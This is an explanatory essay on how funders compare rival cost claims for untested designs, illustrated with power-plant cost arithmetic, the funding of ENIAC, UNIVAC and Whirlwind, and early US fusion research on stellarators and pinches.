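# How funders chose among rival designs in computing, fusion, supersonic flight and AI

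## Why rival cost claims are hard to compare

Funders of new technology often have to decide which of several rival designs to pay for before anyone has built a full-size example. Governments have faced such choices over computers, reactors and aircraft, and private investors now face them over artificial intelligence. The backers of each design estimate what it will cost. Often those estimates cannot all be true, and the funder has no finished machine to check them against.

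A technology's architecture is the basic design by which it works. Two reactors that differ only in their pumps share an architecture, but a water-cooled reactor and one cooled by liquid metal do not. A cost claim is a designer's estimate of what a technology will cost to develop, build or run, and it rests partly on untested assumptions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, sets a demanding standard for official estimates. Its *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* says they should cover every cost over the life of the system and document the assumptions behind them, and its *12 Step Estimating Process* also tells estimators to define what they include and exclude. For a new architecture, much of that information does not exist yet.

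### Two power plants and one untested number

The costs of power plants should be easy to compare, because every plant sells the same product, the megawatt-hour (MWh). Analysts usually compare plants by levelized cost, the average revenue per MWh that a plant needs to recover what it costs to build and run. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains the calculation in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026). It multiplies the cost of building the plant by a yearly capital charge, adds the fixed running costs, divides by the plant's yearly output, then adds the cost per MWh of fuel and anything else that rises with output. The capital charge, like a mortgage payment, repays the investors and gives them a return. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, gives the formula for the charge in its *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE)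 Calculator Documentation*. A return of 7% over thirty years requires a charge of about 8% a year.

Suppose we charge two plants 8% each and ignore fuel and running costs. Plant A costs $5 billion, has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW) and runs 80% of the time. Plant B, a newer design, costs $2 billion, has a capacity of 400 MW and runs 50% of the time.

| | Capital charge per year | Output per year | Capital cost per MWh |
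|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, running 80% of the time | $400 million | 7.0 million MWh | about $57 |
| Plant B, running 50% of the time | $160 million | 1.75 million MWh | about $91 |
| Plant B, running 90% of the time | $160 million | 3.15 million MWh | about $51 |

Plants A and B both cost $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity, so the comparison depends on how much of the time they run. B's electricity is cheaper than A's if B runs more than 80% of the time, and more expensive if it runs less. If B's designers assume it will run 90% of the time and A's designers assume it will run 50%, they will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every other figure. Nobody can know the actual figure until a B plant has run for a while.

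*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of them the first of their kind. In the second half-year after start-up, plants that used only steps already proven in commercial service averaged 94% of their design capacity, while plants with at least one new step averaged 66%. Financial analyses had routinely assumed high performance for both.

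### Where the estimates part ways

Rival camps can disagree about other numbers besides running time. They make conflicting claims because they rely on different untested physics or engineering, count different things, and assume different demand.

Designs that exist only on paper tend to look best. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wrote in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953) that reactors in the study phase are simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build. Reactors under construction, he wrote, are late, expensive, heavy and complicated, and they need an immense amount of work on apparently trivial matters such as corrosion. He gave the example of designers who assumed that a ton of uranium would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat, when no fuel element of the kind they had in mind had passed 4,000. Rickover was not a neutral party,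 and the assumption eventually proved attainable, since reactors now exceed 60,000. The disagreement was over how much time and money it would take to reach 10,000.

Merrow and colleagues measured that gap. The earliest estimates for their plants, made during research and development, averaged 49% of the final cost after adjustment for inflation. The average rose to 62%, 78% and 83% as engineers learned more, and reached 93% only when the detailed engineering was complete. Most of the error was associated with how much of the technology was new, how well the firm had defined the site and project, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, regulation, strikes and bad weather, which are often blamed, explained little of it. A straightforward comparison of estimates therefore favours whichever design is less developed. If plant B's $2 billion were an early estimate with the average error, B would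 cost about $4.1 billion, and its power would cost about $104 per MWh even with the plant running 90% of the time.

Doubling every early estimate would not correct for this, because the earliest RAND estimates ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters of the final cost within one standard deviation of the average. Overruns also differ by technology. Power Magazine reported that Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found that the average project ran about 40% over budget. Nuclear plants overran by 102.5% and hydropower by 36.7%, so adding 40% to every bid would still leave the typical nuclear bid far too low.

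The RAND sample consists of process plants, so its percentages do not apply to aircraft or computers. The direction of the bias probably applies to them too, because designers in any field cannot estimate the cost of problems they have not yet found.

Cost claims also differ in what they count. For example, NLR notes that an analyst may or may not include transmission lines, research, taxes, subsidies, and damage to public health and the environment. Suppose that A's $5 billion covers site work and a grid connection and B's $2 billion does not. Adding $300 million for them raises B from $51 to about $58 at 90% running time, which erases B's lead even though nobody made an engineering error. NLR's published reactor costs are for "next commercial offerings", meaning plants that come after the first of a kind, so they are not directly comparable with a bid for a first plant.

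Raising the assumed rate of return from 7% to 10% increases A's capital cost from $57 to about $76 per MWh. A high rate raises the cost of a plant that is expensive to build and cheap to fuel much more than that of a plant with the opposite pattern, so the choice of rate alone can change the ranking. Levelized cost also leaves out the value of the power at the time it is delivered. In EIA's worked example, a wind turbine produces power at $84 per MWh but would bring in only $76, partly because the grid needs extra reserves to cover for it. EIA calls direct comparisons of levelized cost across technologies "problematic and misleading" for this reason.

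The remaining difference is demand, meaning both how much of a plant's output people will buy and how many copies of the plant they will order. According to *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that advocates nuclear power, large reactors depend on economies of scale and small ones on economies of volume. A small reactor may therefore start out more expensive and get cheaper as more are built, a pattern that Nøland, Hjelmeland and Korpås found in their model in *Cost Projections of Small Modular Reactors*. The size of the drop depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number built doubles. If B never runs more than half the time and A stays at $57, B matches A at about the 22nd plant with a learning rate of 10%, and at the eighth with 15%. At 1%, B never catches up in practice. Whether B is cheap therefore depends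 on how many plants customers order, and they will order enough only if they believe that B is cheap.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the cost of first plants and overestimate the cost of later ones. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. Nearly all the forecasts had underestimated progress. Models that predicted cost from the number of units deployed, or from time alone, did better than experts. But a new architecture has no deployment record to put into such a model, so funders have to rely on experts.

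### When experts stay far apart

Experts can disagree about costs without being ignorant or biased. For *Exploring the Deployment Potential of Small Modular Reactors*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Abdulla (2014) interviewed sixteen nuclear specialists and gave each the same detailed description of the same reactors. Abdulla asked for upper and lower bounds before the best estimate, to keep the experts from fixing on one number too early, and challenged them to defend their bounds. Their best estimates for a single 45 MW reactor ranged from $4,000 to $16,300 per kilowatt, or $77 to $240 per MWh when converted to levelized cost.

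The experts' reasons for their estimates closely match the three kinds of clash. Eleven experts put the small reactor between $4,000 and $7,700. The other five gave estimates as much as two to three times higher because they thought costs climb steeply as reactors shrink. One expert included the owner's costs, such as site work and transmission upgrades, while others did not. Some expected almost no savings from building repeated units on a site, while others expected savings of 10% or more each time the number of units doubled. Seven experts thought five small reactors on one site would cost more than a single reactor of the same total size, five thought they would not, and four saw little difference.

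This is deep technical disagreement, in which competent experts see the same evidence but give estimates so far apart that their average is no guide. Averaging the estimates of the eleven and the five would describe a reactor that hardly any of the sixteen expected. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Thirteen of the sixteen put the cost of a large reactor within a fairly narrow band, but Abdulla noted the industry's record of overruns and suspected overconfidence.

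*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that gets more from experts by asking them something easier. They rate how complex a design is and how much each copy needs customising, and analysts then infer a learning rate from technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method helps with estimating the cost of later copies, but much less with judging whether the first one will work.

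When a funder can't compare rival cost claims, it has to pay for more information. Parallel funding means paying for two or more rival architectures and choosing between them after learning more. Economists later worked out when the extra designs are worth their cost. Staged funding means releasing money in steps, each depending on a result, with the right to stop in between. The RAND findings are a reason to wait between steps, because the risk of poor performance remains until the first plant is running well. A firm that starts the second plant too early loses most of what it could have learned from the first.

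The most valuable result a stage can produce is a decisive test, a measurement that both supporters and opponents of a design accept as settling a disputed point. Such tests are hard to arrange. A year of operating data might not settle the dispute over plant B's running time, because B's supporters could fairly answer that first plants always run badly in their first year. If the data came from a small pilot plant, opponents could object that good results might not carry over to full size. Merrow and colleagues found that proving a process at small scale did not make it a known technology for estimating cost or performance, and advised that demonstration plants use equipment of full commercial size. Both sides have to agree on the measurement before they see the result, and a test convincing enough to settle the matter may cost nearly as much as the plant.

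A funder eventually makes a downselect, the decision to stop funding some rival architectures and continue with one or a few. Waiting gives the funder more information but means paying for several designs for longer. In *Implications of Early Vendor Down-Select in Defense Acquisition Programs*, a study of US defence programmes, Malloy and Young (2024) linked early downselects to overruns and delays and recommended keeping competitors for longer. Programmes that choose early may differ in other ways, such as being short of money from the start, so the link is at most suggestive.

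### What each kind of funder stands to gain or lose

The same evidence can justify different choices, because funders do not share the same gains and losses.

A military service wants a capability by a certain date. It can accept a high price, and a second design is worth its cost if the failure of the first would leave the service without a weapon. Once the service chooses one design, it may depend on a single supplier that no longer has competition.

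A civil agency spends public money for benefits that go mostly to others, so it has a reason to fund pioneer plants. The first firm to build one bears extra costs, and competitors may learn from its mistakes for free. Merrow and colleagues saw a strong case for government help where those costs deter firms from a technology with large social benefits. But an agency earns no profit from a success and has to explain each failure to legislators. The RAND team also thought the Department of Energy was worse placed than industry to learn from its errors, because it lacked experience and data, and politics made it tempting to blame inflation and regulation.

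A company can profit from the first plant, from later ones and from licences, but it may be slow to back an architecture that would replace its own products. Chemical and oil firms in the RAND study commonly demanded after-tax returns of 25% to 40% from unproven technology, to allow for the overruns they had learned to expect. At a capital charge of 25%, plant A's power would cost about $178 per MWh. Requiring such high returns rules out many sound projects as well as bad ones. Managers sometimes weakened this precaution by sending estimates back as "too high", and the reduced figures proved less accurate than the ones they had rejected.

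A venture fund pools outside investors' money to buy shares in young companies. It can lose only what it invests but can make many times that amount on one success, so it can rationally back a design that will probably fail. It must also sell its shares within some years. If the buyer believes the company's cost claim, the fund can make money before anyone has tested that claim.

Philanthropists don't seek a financial return, so they can pay for work that nobody could sell, or for tests that every company would rather someone else fund. They give up whatever else the money could have achieved. They have no customers or voters to tell them they chose badly, so they may not find out for a long time.

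### The limits of historical cases

Past choices are the best evidence of how funders behave when cost claims conflict, but famous cases are not a random sample. Historians write about triumphs and expensive scandals, and a design that a committee turned down after one meeting leaves them little to study. Larger data sets have a milder form of this bias. The RAND plants came from firms willing to share their records, and the 662 energy projects had all been completed.

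The other limit is that nobody saw how the dropped designs would have done. In an earlier phase of its research, the RAND team examined ten energy process plant projects. Cost estimates rose sharply for all ten, firms built only four, and three of those performed poorly. Nobody knows what the other six would have cost. Funding also changes the designs that receive it. Suppose a funder drops plant B at $91 per MWh. Nobody then builds the 22nd copy, while A gets decades of spending and practice and ends up looking like the obvious choice, whether or not it was. A historian can still find out what the funders knew when they chose, and whether the design they kept ever met its cost claim.

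## Early computers and their funders, 1943 to 1953

### Relays against vacuum tubes

In 1943 an engineer who wanted a fast digital calculator could build it from relays or from vacuum tubes. Relays are switches operated by electromagnets, and telephone companies had decades of experience with them. Vacuum tubes have no moving parts and switch a current roughly a thousand times faster than relays. But tubes burned out like light bulbs, and nobody had yet made thousands of them work together.

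The US Army could use faster calculation to produce the firing tables its gunners aimed with. Each table required about 3,000 shell trajectories, and a person with a desk calculator took about twenty hours to calculate one. The differential analyser, a mechanical machine that solved equations with turning shafts and wheels, took about fifteen minutes per trajectory, so a single table occupied it for a month. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert of the University of Pennsylvania proposed an all-electronic machine, the ENIAC, that would calculate a trajectory in less than a minute.

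Members of the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian science for the war, doubted that ENIAC would work. It ended up with about 18,000 tubes, and if tubes lasted 2,500 hours on average, one would fail about every eight minutes. George Stibitz, who designed relay calculators at Bell Telephone Laboratories and advised the committee, expected electronic equipment to take four to six times as long to develop as relay equipment. The doubters knew the subject, but some had a stake in rival machines, since Bell built relay calculators and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built differential analysers.

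The Army paid anyway, because its ballistics laboratory was falling behind on firing tables and a failed calculator would cost very little by wartime standards. The Army also limited its risk by funding the work in stages. The first contract, in June 1943, paid $61,700 for six months of work, out of an expected total of about $150,000. The final cost was about $487,000, partly because the machine grew a good deal during construction.

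Stibitz was right that ENIAC would miss the war, since it ran its first problem late in 1945. The worry about tubes proved wrong. Eckert ran them far below their rated power, and once the operators learned to leave the machine on, it lost about one tube every two days. The Army had also ordered a relay computer from Bell for about half a million dollars. It arrived in 1947, after ENIAC was running, so relays saved no time in this case.

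### The dispute over memory

ENIAC could hold only twenty numbers, and storing each one took about 550 tubes. Operators set up a new problem by replugging cables. By 1945 its designers and John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the Army, wanted the next machine to keep its instructions in the same fast memory as its numbers. That meant storing a thousand numbers or more, which would have taken over half a million tubes with ENIAC's method. Computer designers therefore needed a new way to store a bit, a single 0 or 1.

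Eckert favoured the mercury delay line. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns an electrical pulse into sound. A crystal at the other end turns the sound back into electricity, and a circuit reshapes the pulse and sends it through again. A pulse stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Sound crosses a metre and a half of mercury in about a thousandth of a second, so at a million pulses a second one mercury tube holds about a thousand bits with only a handful of vacuum tubes. The method was cheap and fairly dependable if the temperature stayed steady, but the computer had to wait for the right pulse to come round.

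Electrostatic tubes offered a way to avoid the wait. In the Williams tube, which Frederic Williams developed at Manchester in England, an electron beam left patches of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube like the one in an old television. The beam could go straight to any patch and read it, but the charge leaked away in a fraction of a second, so the machine had to keep rewriting it. The electronics company RCA developed the Selectron, which used a grid of crossed bars to pick out one cell and a steady flood of electrons to hold its charge. RCA planned a tube of 4,096 bits and delivered one of 256. MIT developed a third kind for Whirlwind, the computer it was building for the Navy.

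Jay Forrester, the engineer who led Whirlwind, compared the five-year cost of three kinds of memory in *Discussion of the Comments on Project Whirlwind* (January 1950). One was the magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that was slow but held a great deal. He argued that cost per bit was the wrong measure, because by that standard punched paper tape would be the best choice. Instead, he divided the number of bits by the access time in millionths of a second and calculated the cost per unit of the result.

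| | Magnetic drum | Mercury line | MIT storage tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 120,000 | 43,000 | 32,000 |
| Access time (millionths of a second) | 16,000 | 150 | 10 |
| Five-year cost | $40,000 | $45,000 | $252,000 |
| Cost per bit | $0.33 | $1.05 | $7.90 |
| Cost per unit of performance | $5,300 | $157 | $79 |

The storage tube is the most expensive by one measure but the cheapest per unit of performance. The second result depends on an untested number, much like the running time of plant B. Forrester assumed that each tube would hold about 1,000 bits, so that 32 tubes would hold 32,000. The tubes he had in stock held 256. A 1,024-bit tube had run for short periods in the laboratory, but he did not consider it ready for a computer. At 256 bits per tube, the cost per unit of performance rises to about $308, roughly twice that of mercury. To match mercury, each tube had to hold about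 500 bits.

The case for electrostatic storage tubes rested on speed as well as cost. Forrester thought they were the only memory fast enough for a computer that had to keep up with outside events, such as the movements of an aircraft. A funder who only wanted equations solved could accept the slower mercury delay lines.

American funders backed more than one kind of computer. In 1949 a panel of the Defense Department's Research and Development Board collected cost estimates for the machines then under way, and *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975) lists these estimates. The speeds below are those Forrester took from the panel's report, and most were design figures for unfinished machines.

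| Machine | Main funder | Fast memory | Multiplications per second | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDVAC, Pennsylvania | Army | Mercury lines | 300 | $470,000 |
| UNIVAC, Eckert–Mauchly | Census Bureau and private buyers | Mercury lines | 330 | $400,000 to $500,000 |
| Hurricane, Raytheon | Navy | Mercury lines | 1,200 | $460,000 |
| Princeton machine, von Neumann | Army and Navy | Selectrons planned, Williams tubes used | 2,000 | $650,000 |
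| Zephyr, Los Angeles | National Bureau of Standards | Williams tubes | 2,600 | $170,000 |
| Whirlwind, MIT | Navy, later Air Force | MIT storage tubes, later magnetic cores | 10,000 | $3 million, plus $750,000 of earlier research |

Between them, federal agencies were funding rival architectures at the same time, but nobody had planned this. The panel complained that no central body reviewed or coordinated the work.

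### A company that sold computers at fixed prices

Eckert and Mauchly left the university in 1946 after a quarrel over patents and started a company to sell computers. Their first customer was the Census Bureau, which bought through the National Bureau of Standards. They agreed to develop the UNIVAC for $300,000, though they thought it would cost about $400,000, and expected to recover the difference on later sales.

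The government paid in instalments and the company ran short of cash. In 1947 it also agreed to build a smaller computer, BINAC, for the aircraft maker Northrop. The price was $100,000, most of it paid in advance. BINAC cost about $278,000 to build and arrived more than a year late. Meanwhile the company sold UNIVACs to the Prudential insurance company and the market-research firm A. C. Nielsen for about $150,000 each, a third of what the Defense Department panel thought one would cost.

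The Navy covered cost overruns at MIT, but Eckert and Mauchly had to cover their own, so they needed investors. In 1948 American Totalisator, which made the betting boards at racetracks, invested about $500,000 for 40% of their company's shares. Harry Straus, the executive who had backed the deal, died in a plane crash in October 1949, and American Totalisator withdrew its support. In February 1950 Eckert and Mauchly sold the business to Remington Rand, which made typewriters and office equipment. Remington Rand paid back most of American Totalisator's money and gave the founders salaries and a share of future patent income.

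The Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC in March 1951. Remington Rand tried to raise the price for the two private customers, and both eventually cancelled. Remington Rand later sold UNIVACs for more than $1 million each. The machine worked and sold, so the investors had been right about the technology. Eckert-Mauchly failed because it had promised prices based on an early estimate that was too low, and it had no money to cover the difference.

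### Whirlwind: from flight trainer to computer

Whirlwind began as a way to save money on flight trainers. During the war the Navy needed a separate ground trainer for every type of warplane. Captain Luis de Florez, who ran its Special Devices Division, wanted one trainer that instructors could adjust to simulate any of them. MIT's engineers wanted pilots to be able to use it to try out aircraft designs before anyone built them. The Navy hired MIT in December 1944.

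A trainer has to work in real time, calculating how the aircraft would respond when the pilot moves the stick and moving the cockpit before the pilot notices a delay. Forrester's group first planned an analogue machine, which represents quantities by voltages or the turning of shafts. In 1945 Perry Crawford, an MIT engineer who soon joined the Special Devices Division, suggested a digital computer instead. A digital machine fast enough to simulate an aircraft could do many other things, and the group's interest shifted to those. In October 1947 Forrester and his deputy, Robert Everett, described how Whirlwind could combine radar and sonar reports for ten ships hunting five submarines. The group stopped work on the cockpit in June 1948, and it had been scrapped by the end of the year.

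By then Whirlwind's money came from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress had created in 1946 and which had absorbed the Special Devices Division. Supervision of the project passed gradually to ONR's Mathematics Branch under Mina Rees, who regarded a computer mainly as a tool for scientific calculation. Redmond and Smith use both sides' files in their account of the quarrel. MITRE, a company that grew out of Whirlwind, paid for their research, and they tend to side with the engineers, although they report the critics' case at length.

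Forrester gave his critics grounds for complaint. In January 1947 he reported that construction of the main computer would start six months late. He had spent $305,000, expected to spend another $728,000 over the next eighteen months, and could not say when the storage tubes would be ready. Rees wrote that visitors found "too much talk and not enough machine". Warren Weaver, a mathematician who advised the Navy on research, liked the staff but could not find out whether they were building a simulator or a general-purpose computer. He wondered whether the project's ambition was keeping it from doing a simpler job well.

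ONR kept asking why Whirlwind cost so much more than von Neumann's machine at the Institute for Advanced Study. Forrester replied that Whirlwind was faster, further along and better suited to the Navy's needs. He conceded that it would probably end up costing more than double, the ratio ONR had forecast, but said that von Neumann had no estimate for a finished machine. Francis Murray, a Columbia mathematician whom the Navy sent to compare the two, found that they shared a logical ancestry but were otherwise very different. Von Neumann thought Murray had overstated the contrast, but he told Rees that two approaches were desirable in such a new field and that it was reasonable "not to place all bets on the same chance".

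The groups also worked differently. Princeton was building a single experimental machine, and its engineers would go back and improve each part as they found its faults. MIT was building a prototype for later copies. Forrester's group researched, designed and tested at the same time and pursued several solutions to a problem at once. They admitted this was less efficient and more expensive, but argued it was quicker.

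### The 1948 forecast and the Navy's cuts

Forrester's estimate for the year to June 1949 rose from $500,000 in the spring of 1947 to $940,000 that October and $1.2 million in December. In August 1948, a month into that year, MIT asked for $1.83 million for fifteen months. Admiral Paul Lee, the head of ONR, had already decided on $900,000. MIT's request was close to the $1.85 million that Lee had told Congress ONR would commit to all mathematical research.

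Karl Compton, MIT's president, had to decide whether to defend the project. He asked for an estimate of the total cost of military computing and received it nine days later. Forrester, Boyd and colleagues (1948), in *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, estimated that the work would take fifteen years and cost $2 billion, with perhaps another $2 billion to equip the services for war. A first stage, taking four years and costing $65 million, would show whether the rest was worth doing.

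They reached the figure by estimating how many technical staff each line of work would need each year and allowing $20,000 a person for all costs, including materials and overhead, except training. They also compared computers in 1948 with radar in 1937. The computers were only a small part of the total, and most of the money was for field tests, training and the equipment around them. They asked readers to take the figures "as a warning" rather than a budget, and said that groups expecting to buy a computer off the shelf by 1951 would be disappointed.

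The $2 billion estimate came from people who hoped to do the work, and nobody could check it. It also wasn't directly comparable with the Navy's figures, because ONR was asking what one computer should cost, while Forrester was pricing a way of running air defence, missile guidance and air traffic control. Whirlwind cost little compared with $2 billion, but far more than Princeton's computer.

Compton backed the project. In December 1948, MIT sent its senior people to argue with ONR. One of them pointed out that the money would last only four months and that MIT gave its staff three months' notice. The Navy added $300,000, but its support shrank after that.

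| Year to June | What Forrester sought | Navy | Air Force, for air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | About $1.47 million | $1.2 million | None |
| 1950 | About $1.2 million | $750,000 | None |
| 1951 | $1.15 million | $300,000 | $480,000 |

The Air Force also paid $122,400 for a study of air traffic control that ran from March 1949 to April 1950. No comparable yearly figures exist for Princeton, but the panel estimated the cost of that whole machine at $650,000. Whirlwind received nearly twice that in the year to June 1949 alone.

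ONR's own staff were scathing. R. J. Bergemann wrote in December 1949 that Raytheon had done far more with its Hurricane computer for less money. Within a year another Navy official recommended ending the Raytheon contract because the company could not meet its schedule or its cost estimate. Cheap, unfinished machines were a poor basis for comparison, but almost nothing else was available in 1949.

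### The panel's report and Forrester's reply

The Defense Department panel had three members: Lyman Fink of General Electric, Gervais Trichel of Chrysler and Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories. Nyquist had visited Whirlwind for ONR that spring with a group that praised its engineering. The panel looked at thirteen machines that would cost about $10 million in total, more than a quarter of it for Whirlwind. In its report of 1 December 1949, the panel commended Whirlwind's staff, training and technical reports but said it could find no suitable use for the machine. If the Navy could not find one either, the panel said, it should stop paying to complete Whirlwind.

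The other criticisms were more specific. Whirlwind was disproportionately large compared with projects that had clearer aims. It handled numbers of only 16 bits, or about five decimal digits. Its memory was very small, its storage tubes were expensive, and its plans for getting data in and out were vague. Changes of supervisor within the Navy had harmed its direction.

Forrester answered on 13 January 1950 that demanding a single named use was a mistake, like criticising a company for building a factory before it had sold all the future output. The Army had designed ENIAC for ballistics but used it for much else, and Northrop's BINAC had also ended up doing other work. Whirlwind was meant for the class of problems that have to be solved in real time. The panel had written that the country was doing too little of that work, but had failed to recognise that Whirlwind was doing most of it.

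On scale, Forrester pointed out that the panel had left out the Navy's computing laboratory in St Paul, Minnesota, which was using some of Whirlwind's designs and had about three times its budget. Nearly all of Whirlwind's costs appeared in one contract, while other projects spread theirs over several. The panel had also spent only one day at MIT, on the first of its visits.

Some of his answers were weaker. He said that changes of supervisor had not altered the specifications, which may be true, but Forrester himself had told the Navy in 1947 that the machine had become considerably more extensive than planned and would need six more months. He gave way in part on the use of the machine. No contract existed for any particular application, and he agreed that it was time to arrange some.

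Whether 16-bit numbers were adequate depended on the machine's purpose. Scientists needed longer numbers, which Whirlwind could handle only in pieces. Forrester thought this would slow it by a factor of 5 to 20, from 10,000 multiplications a second to between 500 and 2,000. It would then be no faster than the Princeton machine, at four or five times the price. For tracking an aircraft, 16 bits were enough, and Whirlwind would be five times as fast as the Princeton machine. It would also have to be more reliable, because a scientific calculation could be run again after an error, but an error in directing a fighter may kill somebody.

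The panel got some facts wrong and compared a real-time machine with scientific ones, but its report was about right as a judgement of Whirlwind as a scientific computer. Its doubts about the memory were also reasonable, because Forrester's cost claim relied heavily on a tube he did not yet have. Redmond and Smith blame the panel's inconsistency over real-time work on conventional attitudes. A kinder reading is that the panel wanted to see a committed customer. Many officers could imagine using a real-time computer, but in December 1949 none had undertaken to pay for one.

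### The Air Force finds a use

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most Americans expected it. The Air Force's system for defending the country against bombers relied on people to read radar screens, pass on reports by voice radio and work out by hand where to send fighters. George Valley, an MIT physicist, led a committee looking for a better system, and he needed a machine that could combine reports from many radars almost instantly.

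In January 1950 Valley mentioned this to a colleague, Jerome Wiesner, who suggested he talk to Forrester. They had lunch on 27 January, two weeks after Forrester sent his reply to the panel. Valley then went to see Whirlwind, which was running on a temporary memory, and took away the 1947 papers on hunting submarines. He came back three days later with three members of his committee.

On 6 March ONR and MIT met to settle Whirlwind's budget. In the morning, with Forrester absent, MIT agreed to keep the project within $250,000 for the following year. In the afternoon Valley offered about $500,000 from the Air Force for experiments in air defence.

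The panel revised its report that spring. In the final version, dated 15 June 1950, it still objected to Whirlwind's past spending but called the new objective suitable and important enough to justify the cost. The machine had made some progress, and the panel described its memory more favourably. Whirlwind cost the same and still worked with short numbers, so the main difference was that it now had a willing buyer.

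Rees said years later that Whirlwind had been lucky. Its timing certainly was, since without the Soviet bomb the project might well have shrunk to routine scientific work. Redmond and Smith think other uses might have turned up, because Forrester was looking hard for them, but nobody can check that. The Navy deserves some credit for paying for three years for a machine its own staff distrusted. If it had stopped in 1948, Valley would have had no machine to consider. The case doesn't show that funders should always keep paying until a use appears, because projects that never find one are seldom remembered.

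### Magnetic cores

In April 1951 Whirlwind successfully used radar data to direct fighters to intercept other aircraft. This came close to a decisive test for air defence, because sceptics and supporters could both see whether the aircraft met. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory that year to develop a national system, which became SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The Air Force later spent billions of dollars on it, so the 1948 forecast looks less extravagant in hindsight, although the two totals cover different things.

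The storage tubes remained the weak point because they needed constant attention and the memory failed every few hours. Forrester had been working since 1949 on magnetic-core memory, as had Jan Rajchman at RCA and others. A core is a tiny ring that can be magnetized in either direction, clockwise for 1 and anticlockwise for 0. The rings sit in a grid with wires running through them. To choose one ring, the computer sends half the current needed to reverse it along one row and half along one column. Only the ring where the two wires cross receives enough current to flip. If it flips, it produces a pulse in another wire that runs through all the rings, and the presence or absence of that pulse shows which bit the ring held. Reading erases the bit, so the computer writes it back straight away.

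Magnetic cores had nothing to burn out and kept their contents without power, and the computer could reach any of them in a few millionths of a second. They were expensive at first because workers had to thread each tiny ring by hand.

MIT's engineers put core memory into Whirlwind in August 1953. The machine ran about twice as fast, the time between memory failures rose from about two hours to about two weeks, and memory maintenance fell from four hours a day to two hours a week. The storage tube, on which the Navy had spent so much money and Forrester had based his 1950 cost claim, was now obsolete. IBM built the SAGE computers with core memory, and most computers used cores for main memory until the early 1970s.

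## Fusion, 1951 to 1969: several designs funded until a measurement decided

In 1951, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began paying for research on fusion power, though nobody knew whether it was possible. The AEC funded several rival designs for almost two decades, until a British measurement on a Soviet machine helped turn many laboratories towards that machine's design.

### What a fusion reactor needs

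Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy kinds of hydrogen. Ordinary water contains deuterium, and a reactor could make its own tritium from lithium. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. The fuel must therefore be extremely hot. At such temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of charged particles.

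The AEC explained the requirements to Congress in a 1966 paper, later published in a journal as Bishop, Dean and Post (2011), *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research*. The fuel has to be hotter than about 100 million °C, and it has to be dense enough and stay in place long enough for the fusion energy to exceed the losses. For deuterium and tritium, the number of ions (charged nuclei) per cubic centimetre, multiplied by the average time in seconds that an ion stays in the machine, has to exceed about 300 trillion. In a plasma of 100 trillion ions per cubic centimetre, about a hundred-thousandth of the density of air, the ions therefore have to stay in the machine for about three seconds. At a hundred times that density, 0.03 seconds would be enough, but the plasma's outward pressure would be a hundred times higher.

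The ions would hit the wall in less than a millionth of a second if nothing held them. A magnetic field can hold them, because a charged particle in a strong field winds tightly around the field lines instead of crossing them. The particle can still move freely along the lines, so plasma in a straight magnetized tube escapes through the ends.

### Four designs and their leaks

Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, invented the stellarator in 1951. It has no open ends because its tube forms a ring. But bending the tube makes the magnetic field weaker on the outside of the bend, and the plasma drifts outwards to the wall. Spitzer twisted the ring into a figure of eight, so that a particle drifting towards the wall on one bend would drift away from it on the next. Later stellarators used extra magnet windings to get the same effect. Because coils outside the plasma produce the whole field,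 a stellarator could in principle run continuously.

The plasma escaped much faster than collisions between particles could explain. Stix (1998), in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, recalls that one 1958 machine never held its plasma for more than a few tens of millionths of a second. Losses in Model C, the large stellarator Princeton started up in 1961, followed a pattern the physicist David Bohm had described in electric arcs, in which plasma escapes faster as it gets hotter. If Bohm's pattern held everywhere, a plasma heated from 5 million to 100 million degrees would escape 20 times as fast, and fusion power might never work.

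The pinch sends a large electric current through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes and heats it. In simple theory the temperature rises with the square of the current, which seemed to promise quick success. But the squeezed plasma buckles almost at once and hits the wall. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch, had reached more than 3 million degrees. They were wrong, because instabilities in the plasma had accelerated some ions, and these produced the neutrons that looked like a sign of fusion.

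American laboratories gave up on ring-shaped pinches. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, continued with a type of pinch in which a sudden magnetic pulse crushes plasma in a straight tube. In 1963 one of these machines reached fusion temperatures and produced 370 watts for three millionths of a second, or about a thousandth of a joule. The plasma then escaped through the ends of the tube.

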